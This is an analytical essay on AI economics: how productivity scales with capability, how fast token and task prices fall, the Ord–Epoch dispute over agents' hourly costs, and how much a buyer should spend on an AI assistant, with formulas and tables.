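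Fable 5 led another test, of office work, but fully solved only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model cleared 12% on GDPx, a November 2026 test of long professional assignments, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. SemiAnalysis, which built GDPx, noted that expert graders on GDPval, OpenAI's earlier test of professional work, agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a sample, so the line between acceptable and unacceptable work is unclear.

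Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) found broader progress when they asked workers to rate AI output on more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. Performance was high and improving across many kinds of work, and the length of task AI could handle doubled about every 3.8 months. They found little sign of sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks. The results look much better than those of the freelance test, probably because most of these tasks are easier to hand over than a whole project.

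### Does value grow faster than intelligence?

Altman's third observation was that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". The best argument for this is that output per person rises fastest when the last parts of a job are automated. If a model does 90% of the work, a person doing the rest can handle 10 jobs instead of one. Automating another 5% of the original work doubles that to 20. At full automation, the employer no longer needs the person.

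Windows on Theory gives a formula for this, in a simplified version of a model by the economist Benjamin Jones:

*productivity = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / λ)*

Here ρ is the share of tasks that people still do, and λ is how much more productive AI is than people at the others. The essay also makes what it calls a very rough assumption about the lengths of tasks in an industry, under which each doubling of the time horizon halves ρ. The table combines the two, starting from a job that people do entirely by themselves, with a productivity of 1. In the last column, AI does its share at no cost, but people always do the 30% of tasks that are physical or personal, so only their share of the other 70% shrinks.

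| Doublings of horizon | Tasks left to people (first two cases) | AI's share costs nothing | AI is 10 times as productive | 30% can never be automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 25% | 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 3.1% | 32 | 7.8 | 3.1 |

Even in the most favourable case, productivity grows only exponentially with the index, doubling each time the horizon doubles, or about every 5 points. It is proportional to training compute raised to the power 0.56, so doubling training compute raises productivity by about 47%. In the other two cases, productivity approaches a ceiling of 10 or 3.3.

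The table's assumption is generous, because it implies that the share of automated tasks would rise from half to 97% in four doublings. Windows on Theory points out that the share of automated work has instead grown slowly and steadily over the past 80 years.

The value of AI work could jump when models cross certain thresholds. A client pays for a finished drawing, so a model that gets one 80% right may earn nothing. The Remote Labor Index shows this kind of growth, with the best result rising more than sixfold from a very low start to 15.8%. However, that rate can double at most twice more before reaching 100%, so the index must eventually flatten. Value would keep accelerating only if models kept crossing new thresholds in harder work.

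Research is the most likely source of lasting acceleration, because better AI could speed up the making of better AI. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times. METR credited roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused it.

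This is the most direct evidence for Altman's side, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs. METR cautioned that the index behind its estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make RL training easier.

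### Bottlenecks, checking and saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work*, argue that more intelligence eventually adds very little if nothing else changes. They divide the economy into physical and intelligence production and treat the two as complements, meaning that each needs the other. For example, even if AI greatly improved a school's teaching materials, the school would still need teachers and classrooms.

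Their evidence is indirect. They cite studies finding that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that cognitive ability declines slightly among the very highest earners. They also note that computing became vastly cheaper without transforming economic growth, and that language models have so far produced small productivity gains across the economy. The IQ evidence covers only the narrow range of human ability, so it doesn't show what a much more capable system could do. The history of computing is more relevant, because American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year while Moore's law advanced at about 40%, according to Windows on Theory.

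The conclusion depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input can replace another, which nobody has measured for AI. Kording and Marinescu borrowed their value from estimates for labour and capital in manufacturing. If virtual services could easily replace physical ones, output in their model would keep growing with AI. Saturation also depends on the stock of machines and buildings staying fixed, but a richer economy would build more of them.

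The time people spend checking AI's work limits how much time it can save, even on purely mental tasks. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. Checking an AI's attempt takes 15 minutes, and if the attempt is wrong, the person still has to spend 60 minutes doing the task. The AI then saves time on average only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. At 80% success, it saves an average of 33 minutes, and at 99% it saves 44. Raising the success rate further can save less than one more minute unless the person stops checking. Checking may also get harder as models improve. The Decoder reports that weaker models make obvious errors, such as missing files, while stronger ones miss details that a reader would notice only by comparing several sources.

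Other tasks are so easy that a stronger model adds little. Merali's study hints at this, since less skilled translators gained four times as much speed from larger models as more skilled ones did. Another doubling of compute does little for someone who already translates quickly and well, and it would do little for an easy text whose first machine translation is already good enough to send.

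## How fast does the price of a given level of capability fall?

The cost of using AI can mean a token price, a task price or a frontier price. The token price is what a developer charges per million tokens a model reads or writes. The task price is the lowest cost of completing a task to a fixed standard, counting all the tokens the model uses. The frontier price is the cost of getting the best result any model can achieve at the time. By most estimates, token and task prices have fallen several-fold a year, while the frontier price has risen at a similar pace.

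### Token prices

OpenAI charged $60 for a million GPT-3 tokens in June 2020, and by February 2025 Google charged $0.10 for a million input tokens with Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of list prices, finds that the median price per million tokens was about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 three years later. In both comparisons, the price fell roughly fourfold a year. Neither adjusts for quality, although Gemini 2.0 Flash beats the original GPT-4, which cost $30 per million input tokens, on most benchmarks.

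Prices fall faster when capability is held fixed. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI measured how quickly the token price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and the rates for other scores ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

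Epoch AI warned that the fastest of these declines were recent and might not last. It has since called the figures less than ideal evidence. They don't account for reasoning models, which may use far more tokens than older models, and developers of cheap models may have trained them to do well on these benchmarks.

### Why price indices disagree

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures software prices by following the same products from month to month. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applied this method to AI models and found that list prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Developers mostly keep an existing model's price the same and release a better model at a similar price, so the method misses nearly all of the improvement.

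Zhu's main index allows for it with a regression:

*log(price) = a + β × capability + month effect*

β is the extra price of a more capable model, and the month effect shows how prices have changed for models of equal capability. Suppose a model one point better normally costs twice as much. If a new model is one point better than an old one but costs the same, the price of a given level of capability has halved, even though no listed price has changed.

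By this measure, prices fell 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

A fall of 40% a year is a factor of only 1.7, far below Epoch's lowest estimate. One reason is that Zhu's index weights popular and obscure models equally. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a similar index fell 86%, and it fell 95% when Zhu weighted the models by use. But even the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability fell only 37% or 57% a year in Zhu's data, depending on the level. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the studies cover different years and levels of capability.

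Zhu measures capability by combining benchmark scores, much as Epoch's index does. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed a pattern we would expect if newer models had trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models but lowered the estimated annual fall in price from 40–59% to 29–32%, depending on the statistical method. A price index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, so Brock's doubt about whether equal steps on a scale represent equal amounts of capability applies to the price estimates too.

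The index also covers only list prices. If large customers' discounts grew over the period, the prices they paid fell faster than Zhu's figures show.

### Task prices

Epoch AI's example from FrontierMath shows that the price of a task can fall while the price per token rises. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored roughly 27% on the test at high reasoning effort, using about 43 million output tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 matched that score at low effort with about 5 million. It used 8.6 times fewer tokens, but the cost fell only about threefold because each token cost nearly three times as much. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

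In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT measured the task price for many more models. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest token prices available at each date between April 2024 and November 2025, then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell. Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

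On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval from 2.4 to 11.5. On a mock version of the AIME maths exam, it fell 11.7-fold, with an interval from 5.3 to 25.9. On SWE-bench Verified, the central estimate was a 4.7-fold fall a year, but it rests on 13 data points, and its interval is wide enough to include a rise in cost. The researchers summarise the results as a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

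That rate applies to a buyer who always picks the cheapest suitable model. Across all the models studied, the cost fell 3.8-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 7-fold on the maths exam. It fell much faster among models in the highest range of GPQA scores, at 31-fold a year, than among those in the lowest range, at 1.7-fold.

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Its researchers Luke Emberson and David Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and game skills. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports a fall of about 47% a quarter, which is about the same rate. For example, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could answer 81% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched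 that score at $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall.

The study found that costs fell fastest at levels of performance that models had only just reached. Costs fell by an average of 66% a quarter when a model first reached a level and 32% a quarter two years later. If those rates lasted a full year, costs would fall 75-fold and less than 5-fold, respectively. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first developer to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. This explanation would also fit the large difference between the highest and lowest scores in the MIT study.

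By comparison, the cost of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025, and the cost of computing fell 1.51-fold a year between 1940 and 2001. These are loose comparisons because sequencing and computing are more uniform products than an AI service that keeps changing. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* also reports that Epoch extrapolated the AI prices from before 2023. Emberson and Roodman also warn that developers may train models specifically for the tests, and that users save less than their figures imply because they don't constantly switch to the cheapest model.

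Zhu also tried to measure the task price across the whole market, but the November 2026 version of the paper withdraws the result reported in an early version. Three variants of the index, each starting in a different month, show annual changes of +36%, +120% and −38%, and the interval around each includes both rises and falls. The number of tokens each model needs for a task was measured only once, in summer 2026, and Zhu had to apply that measurement to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch found to be the cheapest at some level. For these reasons, they can't confirm or contradict the 13-fold estimate.

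### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in the task price into parts by looking separately at open models, which anyone can download and run. Competition should keep the price of an open model close to the cost of running it, so they used the fall in that price to measure technical progress. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, using an estimate that the same computing performance costs 30% less each year. The table is calculated from their published rates, and the figures in each column multiply to give the total, apart from rounding.

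| Source of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Better models and methods | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Competition and other pricing effects | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

Better models and methods account for about a threefold fall in price each year on both tests. The competition row is what remains after the other two, so it also includes any technical difference between open and closed models.

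The hardware figure is consistent with newer data. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. The annual gain since 2016 has been similar. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, making it about 37 times as cost-effective.

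Counting calculations per second may understate the gain for AI agents. To produce each token, a chip also has to read the model's parameters and a record of the earlier text from memory. Large models run on several chips, which have to exchange data. An agent working on a long task accumulates a long record, so memory and communication matter more. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index that includes memory and communication, and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

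Each unit of compute could therefore do nearly 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. The 4.6-fold figure includes the purchase of more chips, so it doesn't measure the fall in price. If the cost of compute kept falling at its usual rate, a dollar of hardware bought about 2.6 times as much agentic work as a year earlier, compared with 1.5 times from cheaper compute alone.

Developers also get more tokens out of the same chips. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, says it cut its serving costs by 20% by having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the core code that runs its models and by making related improvements. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI announced price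 cuts of 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A 20% saving would take Luna's input price from $1 to $0.80 per million tokens, but the new price is $0.20. The rest must come from other savings or a thinner profit margin, and outsiders can't tell how much comes from each.

Distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output, also makes each token cheaper, since a model that uses a tenth as many parameters needs about a tenth of the compute per token. Models can also learn to reason in fewer tokens. Epoch AI says Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning substantially less wordy than Sonnet 3.7's. In the FrontierMath example, using fewer tokens would by itself have cut the cost by more than it actually fell.

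These savings may shrink. Epoch AI expects models below some number of parameters to work poorly as general agents, however they are trained. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured task price may be falling faster than the price of useful work.

### The frontier price

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated that the cost of running the best-scoring model of the day on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The range is rough because it rests on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. This cost can rise even as tokens get cheaper, because the best result can require many more of them. In the researchers' example, if prices fall tenfold but a 1% improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the cost of the best result rises tenfold.

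This spending contributed more to progress on some tests than on others. On GPQA Diamond, the best scores improved 48% faster than the scores of efficient models at constant cost. On the maths exam and SWE-bench Verified, they improved only 14% and 12% faster. The cost of making the best models has grown too, by about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch estimate cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

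### Ord's hourly rate

Greenblatt pointed out that a larger bill may reflect a larger task. Ord's December 2025 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, allows for this by calculating an hourly rate. It divides the cost of a task at the limit of an agent's 50% time horizon by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. If the time horizon and the cost both triple in a year, the hourly rate stays the same.

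Ord used a METR chart that shows how several agents' time horizons grow as they spend more on tokens. Each time horizon grows quickly at first and then levels off. Ord calls the point where an agent's hourly rate is lowest its "sweet spot", and the rate there ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. People on the chart cost at least $120 an hour, and their cost rises roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

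Agents cost far more per hour near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4's hourly cost had risen from $0.40 to $13 by the time its curve began to flatten. At its full 1.5-hour horizon, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for a task that a person would do for $180, and it failed at half of those tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks, or $10 per task, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or $240 per task. The two-hour tasks were 2.7 times as long but cost about 25 times as much. Over that range, each doubling of spending lengthened the task GPT-5 could do by only about 24%.

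Ord found that agents with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly rates, both at the sweet spot and near the limit. He concluded that some of the growth in METR's time horizons comes from an unsustainable rise in spending, and that practical use will fall further behind what the best agents can do.

Ord calls this moderate evidence, and the prices are its weakest part. METR had only estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models, and Ord suspects the estimates were several times too high. If the estimate for o3 was three times too high, its hourly rate at the limit would be about $117, just below the human rate. The chart also includes few models, and Ord didn't plot their rates against their release dates. Grok 4 came out about a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and could handle much longer tasks, yet both cost $0.40 an hour at their best rates.

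### How long the high price lasts

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that Ord had looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, so his analysis can't show how much cheaper the same work becomes later. Suppose building a certain complex web application costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it is $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If it falls fivefold a year, the lower end of Epoch's estimate, it is $10,000 after one year and $2,000 after two.

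A buyer can estimate how long it takes a new ability to become affordable:

*wait in years = ln(launch cost / acceptable cost) / ln(yearly fall)*

o3's cost would have to fall 29-fold to go from $350 an hour to $12, a tenth of the human rate. That would take about two years if the cost fell fivefold each year, and about a year and a half if it fell tenfold.

The gap Ord describes widens only if the hourly rate of the best agents keeps rising. Suppose, for illustration, that this rate triples every year while the cost of any given ability falls tenfold. Each year's new abilities then take almost six months longer to become affordable than those of the year before, and the length of task that people can afford to give an agent grows at about two-thirds the pace of METR's trend. If costs fall only fivefold a year, it grows at about 60% of that pace. Under these assumptions, practical use falls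 further behind what the best agents can do, as Ord argues, but no particular ability stays expensive for long, as Epoch argues.

Researchers could settle the dispute with two measurements. METR could plot the hourly rate of new agents against release date for many models, using the prices customers actually paid. It could also measure how fast the cost of the same long task falls after their release, by giving later, cheaper models the same two-hour tasks and recording the tokens they use, as Zhu recommends doing every month. Epoch's 13-fold estimate comes mostly from short questions, on which small models may do better than on long tasks. If the hourly rate of new agents is flat, the gap won't widen. If it rises as fast as the cost of a given ability falls, practical use will advance at half the pace of METR's trend.

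## How capable an assistant is worth paying for?

Even when every level of capability keeps getting cheaper, a buyer has to choose a level. Take one person who is deciding how much to spend each year on a personal AI assistant. If the logarithmic rule holds, the assistant's capability is

*capability = a + b × log₂(x / p)*

where *x* is the yearly bill and *p* is the price of a unit of compute, so *x / p* is the amount of compute the money buys. As before, *b* is the gain from each doubling. The best bill depends on what an extra point of capability does for the person. It might add a fixed sum, raise what they earn by a percentage, or add nothing once the assistant can do the job.

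### If each point adds a fixed sum

Suppose each point is worth *v* dollars a year. Doubling the bill then always adds *v* × *b* dollars of value, but it costs as much as the person is already paying. Early doublings are a bargain, and later ones cost more than they bring. The bill that leaves the person best off is

*x = v × b / ln 2*

or about 1.44 × *v* × *b*. The price of compute doesn't appear in this formula. If compute becomes half as expensive, the person buys twice as much of it, gets an assistant that is *b* points better, and pays the same bill as before. Better algorithms, which raise *a*, also improve the assistant without changing the bill.

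The table shows the calculation for an imaginary person who earns $60,000 a year and values each IQ point of the assistant's ability at 1% of income, or $600 a year. A gain of 5 points per doubling is close to what models' test scores suggest. The 15-point rate comes from comparing human IQ questions with AI benchmarks, and the 30-point rate is its equivalent when measured against the cost of running a larger model.

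| IQ points per doubling | Value of each doubling | Best yearly bill | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $3,000 | $4,328 | 7% |
| 15 | $9,000 | $12,984 | 22% |
| 30 | $18,000 | $25,969 | 43% |

The first row may be too low for this buyer, who pays to run a model, not to train it. If they get a better assistant by switching to a larger model, then under the Chinchilla rule a gain of 5 points per doubling of training compute becomes 10 points per doubling of running cost, and the best amount to spend is 14% of income.

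Spending somewhat too much or too little does little harm. In the first row, someone who pays half the best bill is about $840 a year worse off than they could be, and someone who pays double is about $1,330 worse off. But someone who pays $240 a year, the price of a $20 monthly subscription, is about $8,400 worse off.

### If each point adds a percentage

Now suppose that value doubles with every *d* points of capability, so it grows as compute to the power *t* = *b/d*. Spending 1% more on compute raises value by about *t*%. That is worth doing as long as the bill is less than the fraction *t* of the value received, so the best bill is

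*x = t × value*

If *t* is 0.1 and the person gets $60,000 of value, the best bill is $6,000. Another 1% on the bill would cost $60 and add $60 of value.

This rule works only when *t* is below 1. If *t* is 1, value is proportional to spending, so the person should buy either nothing or as much as possible. If *t* is above 1, once spending becomes worthwhile, spending more remains worthwhile until the person runs out of income or the developer runs out of compute to sell.

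Cheaper compute raises the bill here. If the price of compute halves, the best bill grows by a factor of 2^(t / (1 − t)), which is 1.08 when *t* is 0.1, 2 when it is 0.5 and 16 when it is 0.8. Small differences in *t* near 1 therefore change spending forecasts a great deal.

### If the assistant only has to be good enough

Many tasks need a certain level of capability and gain nothing from more. To reach a level *C*, the person has to pay

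*x = p × 2^((C − a) / b)*

and this bill falls in proportion to the price of compute. At Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall a year in the price of a given test score, a job that costs $100 a month today would cost less than $8 a year from now and about 60 cents a year after that.

Anthropic's smallest model shows how quickly this can happen. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Haiku 5.5, its third AI model in a month* lists the new model at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Haiku 4.5. The price falls by only 50% for prompts over 100,000 tokens, and the new model uses slightly more tokens for the same text. Anthropic therefore puts the average saving at about 75%, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*. A business that was happy using Haiku 4.5 to sort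 customer emails can pay less by switching.

The new model can also do things the old one couldn't. Anthropic reports that it scored 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work on which Haiku 4.5 scored zero. A customer who wanted to automate such work might now spend more on Haiku than before.

One person's bill usually covers both routine tasks, such as summarising emails, and open-ended work, where a better answer is always worth something. As prices fall, the routine tasks come to cost almost nothing, and most of the bill goes on the open-ended work.

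### What a point of IQ earns

The figure of 1% of income per point is a guess for assistants, but economists have measured something similar for people. Grosse and Zhou reviewed studies from rich countries for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (*Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, 2021) and found that each IQ point in childhood or adolescence went with 0.5% to 2.5% higher earnings in adulthood. They prefer 1.4%, a figure from Ruhm, Lin and Lutter (*Cognitive Performance and Labour Market Outcomes*, 2018).

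Ruhm and his co-authors followed Americans from their teens or early twenties to age 50. They compared people with similar family backgrounds, sociability and self-esteem, because these also affect pay. The gain in pay per point rose from 1.3% at age 30 to 2.2% at 50. *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) found that, in the same group of Americans, each point went with $234 to $616 more income a year but had no clear link to wealth.

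The figure seems to be lower in poorer countries. *Educational and economic returns to cognitive ability in low- and middle-income countries*, a systematic review, cites a study of eight such countries in which people who scored one standard deviation higher in reading earned 4.8% more than others with the same schooling. That is about 0.3% per IQ point.

Because these gains are percentages, they determine *t*. At 1.4% per point, earnings double every 50 points, so *t* is *b*/50. The three gains per doubling in the table give *t* values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so the best amount to spend is 10%, 30% or 60% of the value received. *t* exceeds 1 only at the top of both ranges, where earnings rise 2.5% per point and capability rises 30 points per doubling. In Merali's study, translators' earnings per minute grew as training compute to the power 0.065, which suggests that *t* is near the bottom of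 its range.

These are averages over the ordinary range of human ability, and the best assistants now score near the top of it. Researchers disagree about whether extra points there raise earnings as much as points lower down. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, found that ability stops rising with pay among the best-paid Swedes. They compared the test scores of more than 59,000 men at 18 or 19 with their earnings between 35 and 45, and the plateau began at about €60,000 a year, according to CORDIS's *Do you make much more money than others because you’re smarter?*. A reply, *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, finds that the relation gets steeper near the top.

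A buyer should give the reply more weight on how much pay comes with each level of ability. The Swedish result describes the reverse, how able people are at each level of pay, and the two can differ if some very able people choose badly paid work. The reply reports a steeper relation near the top in both directions.

### Why a rented point may be worth less

Becoming cleverer brings several advantages that having a clever assistant does not, including more schooling. Grosse and Zhou cite estimates that 41% of the effect of ability on men's earnings, and 61% of the effect on women's, came from staying in education longer. An older estimate put the share at 72%. An assistant can help someone study, but a 45-year-old accountant who subscribes to one won't get another degree as a result.

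People also use their own ability all day, including in meetings and in deciding what to work on, but they use the assistant's only on tasks they hand over. Suppose those tasks make up a third of someone's work. Starting with 1.4% of income per point, subtracting the 41% to 72% of that effect that comes through schooling, and dividing by three gives 0.13% to 0.28% of income per point. For the person earning $60,000, at 5 points per doubling, the best bill falls from $4,328 to between about $570 and $1,190 a year, or $50 to $100 a month. The one-third share is an assumption, and the best bill changes in proportion to it.

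Competition may further reduce an assistant's value to the worker who rents it. Employers pay people partly for being better than the other applicants, and renting the same assistant as everyone else doesn't give a worker that advantage. A freelance translator who works twice as fast can take on twice as many clients, but if every translator speeds up, the price of a translation falls and customers get most of the gain.

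Some of the 1.4% may also be unrelated to ability. Grosse and Zhou note that traits such as perseverance and attentiveness raise both test scores and pay, and that some studies find these traits predict earnings better than ability does.

Earnings data could also understate an assistant's value. They describe people who work perhaps 2,000 hours a year, whereas an assistant can work at night and run as several copies at once. They also leave out unpaid work. Counting housework and volunteering raises Americans' estimated lifetime output by 57%, according to Grosse and Zhou, so an assistant that fills in forms or plans meals is worth more than its effect on pay.

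### What subscribers choose

ChatGPT's prices allow a comparison with real choices. In January 2026, OpenAI sold three plans worldwide, Go at $8 a month, Plus at $20 and Pro at $200, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Introduces Lower-Priced Subscription Tier, Ads Coming Soon* (2026). By late September, Pro had three tiers, at $100, $200 and $500 a month, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. If a subscriber has picked the best bill under the fixed-sum rule, we can work out from the price what a point is worth to them. The last column of the table assumes 5 points per doubling.

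| Plan | Yearly bill | Share of a $60,000 income | Implied value of one IQ point a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | $96 | 0.2% | $13 |
| Plus | $240 | 0.4% | $33 |
| Pro 100 | $1,200 | 2% | $166 |
| Pro 200 | $2,400 | 4% | $333 |
| Pro 500 | $6,000 | 10% | $832 |

A Plus subscriber who earns $60,000 behaves as if a point were worth about $30, a twentieth of the $600 in the earlier illustration. A Pro 500 subscriber with the same income behaves as if it were worth $832, or about 1.4% of income. However, people who pay $500 a month probably earn more than $60,000.

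One explanation for the low figures is that assistants are worth little to most people. Another is that people undervalue ability when they have to pay for it. Grosse and Zhou estimate that one extra IQ point in a child adds $10,600 to $13,100 to lifetime earnings, in 2016 dollars, but estimates of what American adults would pay for that point range from $600 to $2,800. The lowest estimate came from a survey about a chemical pollutant, and many respondents didn't believe the chemical could lower IQ. Many people may likewise doubt, perhaps correctly, that an assistant would raise their income.

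Subscribers also pay for more than capability. In January, upgrading from Go to Plus gave them a more advanced model, GPT-5.2 Thinking. Above $100, they mostly get a larger allowance, and the $500 plan adds a faster version of OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Paying five times as much therefore gets them more work, done sooner, from an assistant that is about as capable.

A flat fee also changes how people use the assistant. Until subscribers reach their limit, another question costs them nothing, so they ask questions that they wouldn't pay for one at a time. OpenAI has to ration use. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT’s $200 Pro plan is finally coming back* that OpenAI stopped selling new $200 plans on 10 September because of demand for Astra, then resumed sales on 30 September with about half the previous allowance. Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, gives 30 October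 as the date of the cut for existing subscribers.

OpenAI says that cheaper models and the removal of a five-hour usage limit should make up for the smaller allowance. If so, subscribers get about as much work as before for the same $200. Under the fixed-sum rule, they would have received a better assistant for the same price. Whether buyers get that improvement depends on how much of its savings the developer passes on, which is not part of the formula.

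Employers can pay much more for an assistant than their workers would. A worker on a fixed salary who finishes a report sooner may gain only free time, while the employer gains any extra work done in the time saved. Little is public about what firms spend per worker. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* says that in some regions the monthly bill for heavy corporate use could cover the cost of experienced developers, but it gives no amounts.

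### Paying for the last few points

Buyers who pay by use can see the price of extra capability more directly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge into an index, and reports the average cost per task. The table uses the October version of the index, whose points are not IQ points. Models ran at their maximum reasoning effort unless noted.

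| Change | How many times the cost | Extra index points | Points per doubling of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, from low effort to max | 10.2 | 23 | 6.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 to Claude Opus 5.5, by price per token | 40 | 22 | 4.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol to Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.9 | 3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 | 2 | 0.9 |

The gain per doubling is about a seventh as large in the last two rows as in the first. GPT-6.1 Sol scores 55 for $1.27 a task, while Opus 5.5 scores 58 for $10.04. Since the best bill under the fixed-sum rule is proportional to *b*, a buyer who has reached GPT-6.1 Sol's level has much less reason to spend more than a buyer at the bottom of the scale. Scores are rounded to whole points, so the figures in the last two rows could be off by a third or more.

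For someone who gives the assistant one such task on each of 250 working days a year, Opus 5.5 costs about $2,200 more a year than GPT-6.1 Sol, or $730 for each of its 3 extra index points. The difference of $8.77 a task equals about 18 minutes' pay for someone earning $30 an hour. Opus is the better buy for that person only if it saves that much time on an average task, for example by avoiding mistakes that take an hour to find.

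A model's cost per task depends on the tasks. On the previous version of the index, Opus 5.5 cost $5.98 a task at the same token prices of $4 for input and $20 for output, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. It scored 58 on both versions. The newer tasks presumably take more tokens, so someone with simple requests will pay much less than either figure.

Paying more for a better model can buy a lead of only about a month, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 and scored 5.7% higher on the index. In July, Opus 5 scored 61 on an updated version of the index, against 60 for Fable 5, and cost $2.03 a task instead of $2.75, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

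The most expensive setting doesn't always give the best results. On a programming test from the evaluation company Vals.ai, Opus 5 scored 76.7% at low effort, 82% at medium and 89.8% at high, but 88.3% and 88.4% at the two settings above that. Vals.ai found that the top settings tended to produce more complicated programs with more errors. The drop is small enough to be chance, but these scores give no reason to pay for more than high effort.

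### Sending easy questions to cheap models

A person can use different models for different tasks. Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much per token as Opus 5.5. If someone who uses Opus for everything could send 80% of their tokens to Haiku without loss, their bill would fall by 78%. A program called a router can choose the model automatically by estimating how hard each question is.

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million questions to more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer. About half the questions were real messages to ChatGPT, and most of the rest were reasoning problems. The best single small model answered 71.3% successfully, up from 23.2% for the best one of 2023. Always picking the right small model for each question would raise the share to 88.7%.

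An answer to a chat message counted as successful if another AI model judged it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, then a leading open model. The best small model succeeded on 88.9% of chat messages and 64.9% of reasoning problems. These were single questions without follow-up, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent would work on a project for an hour.

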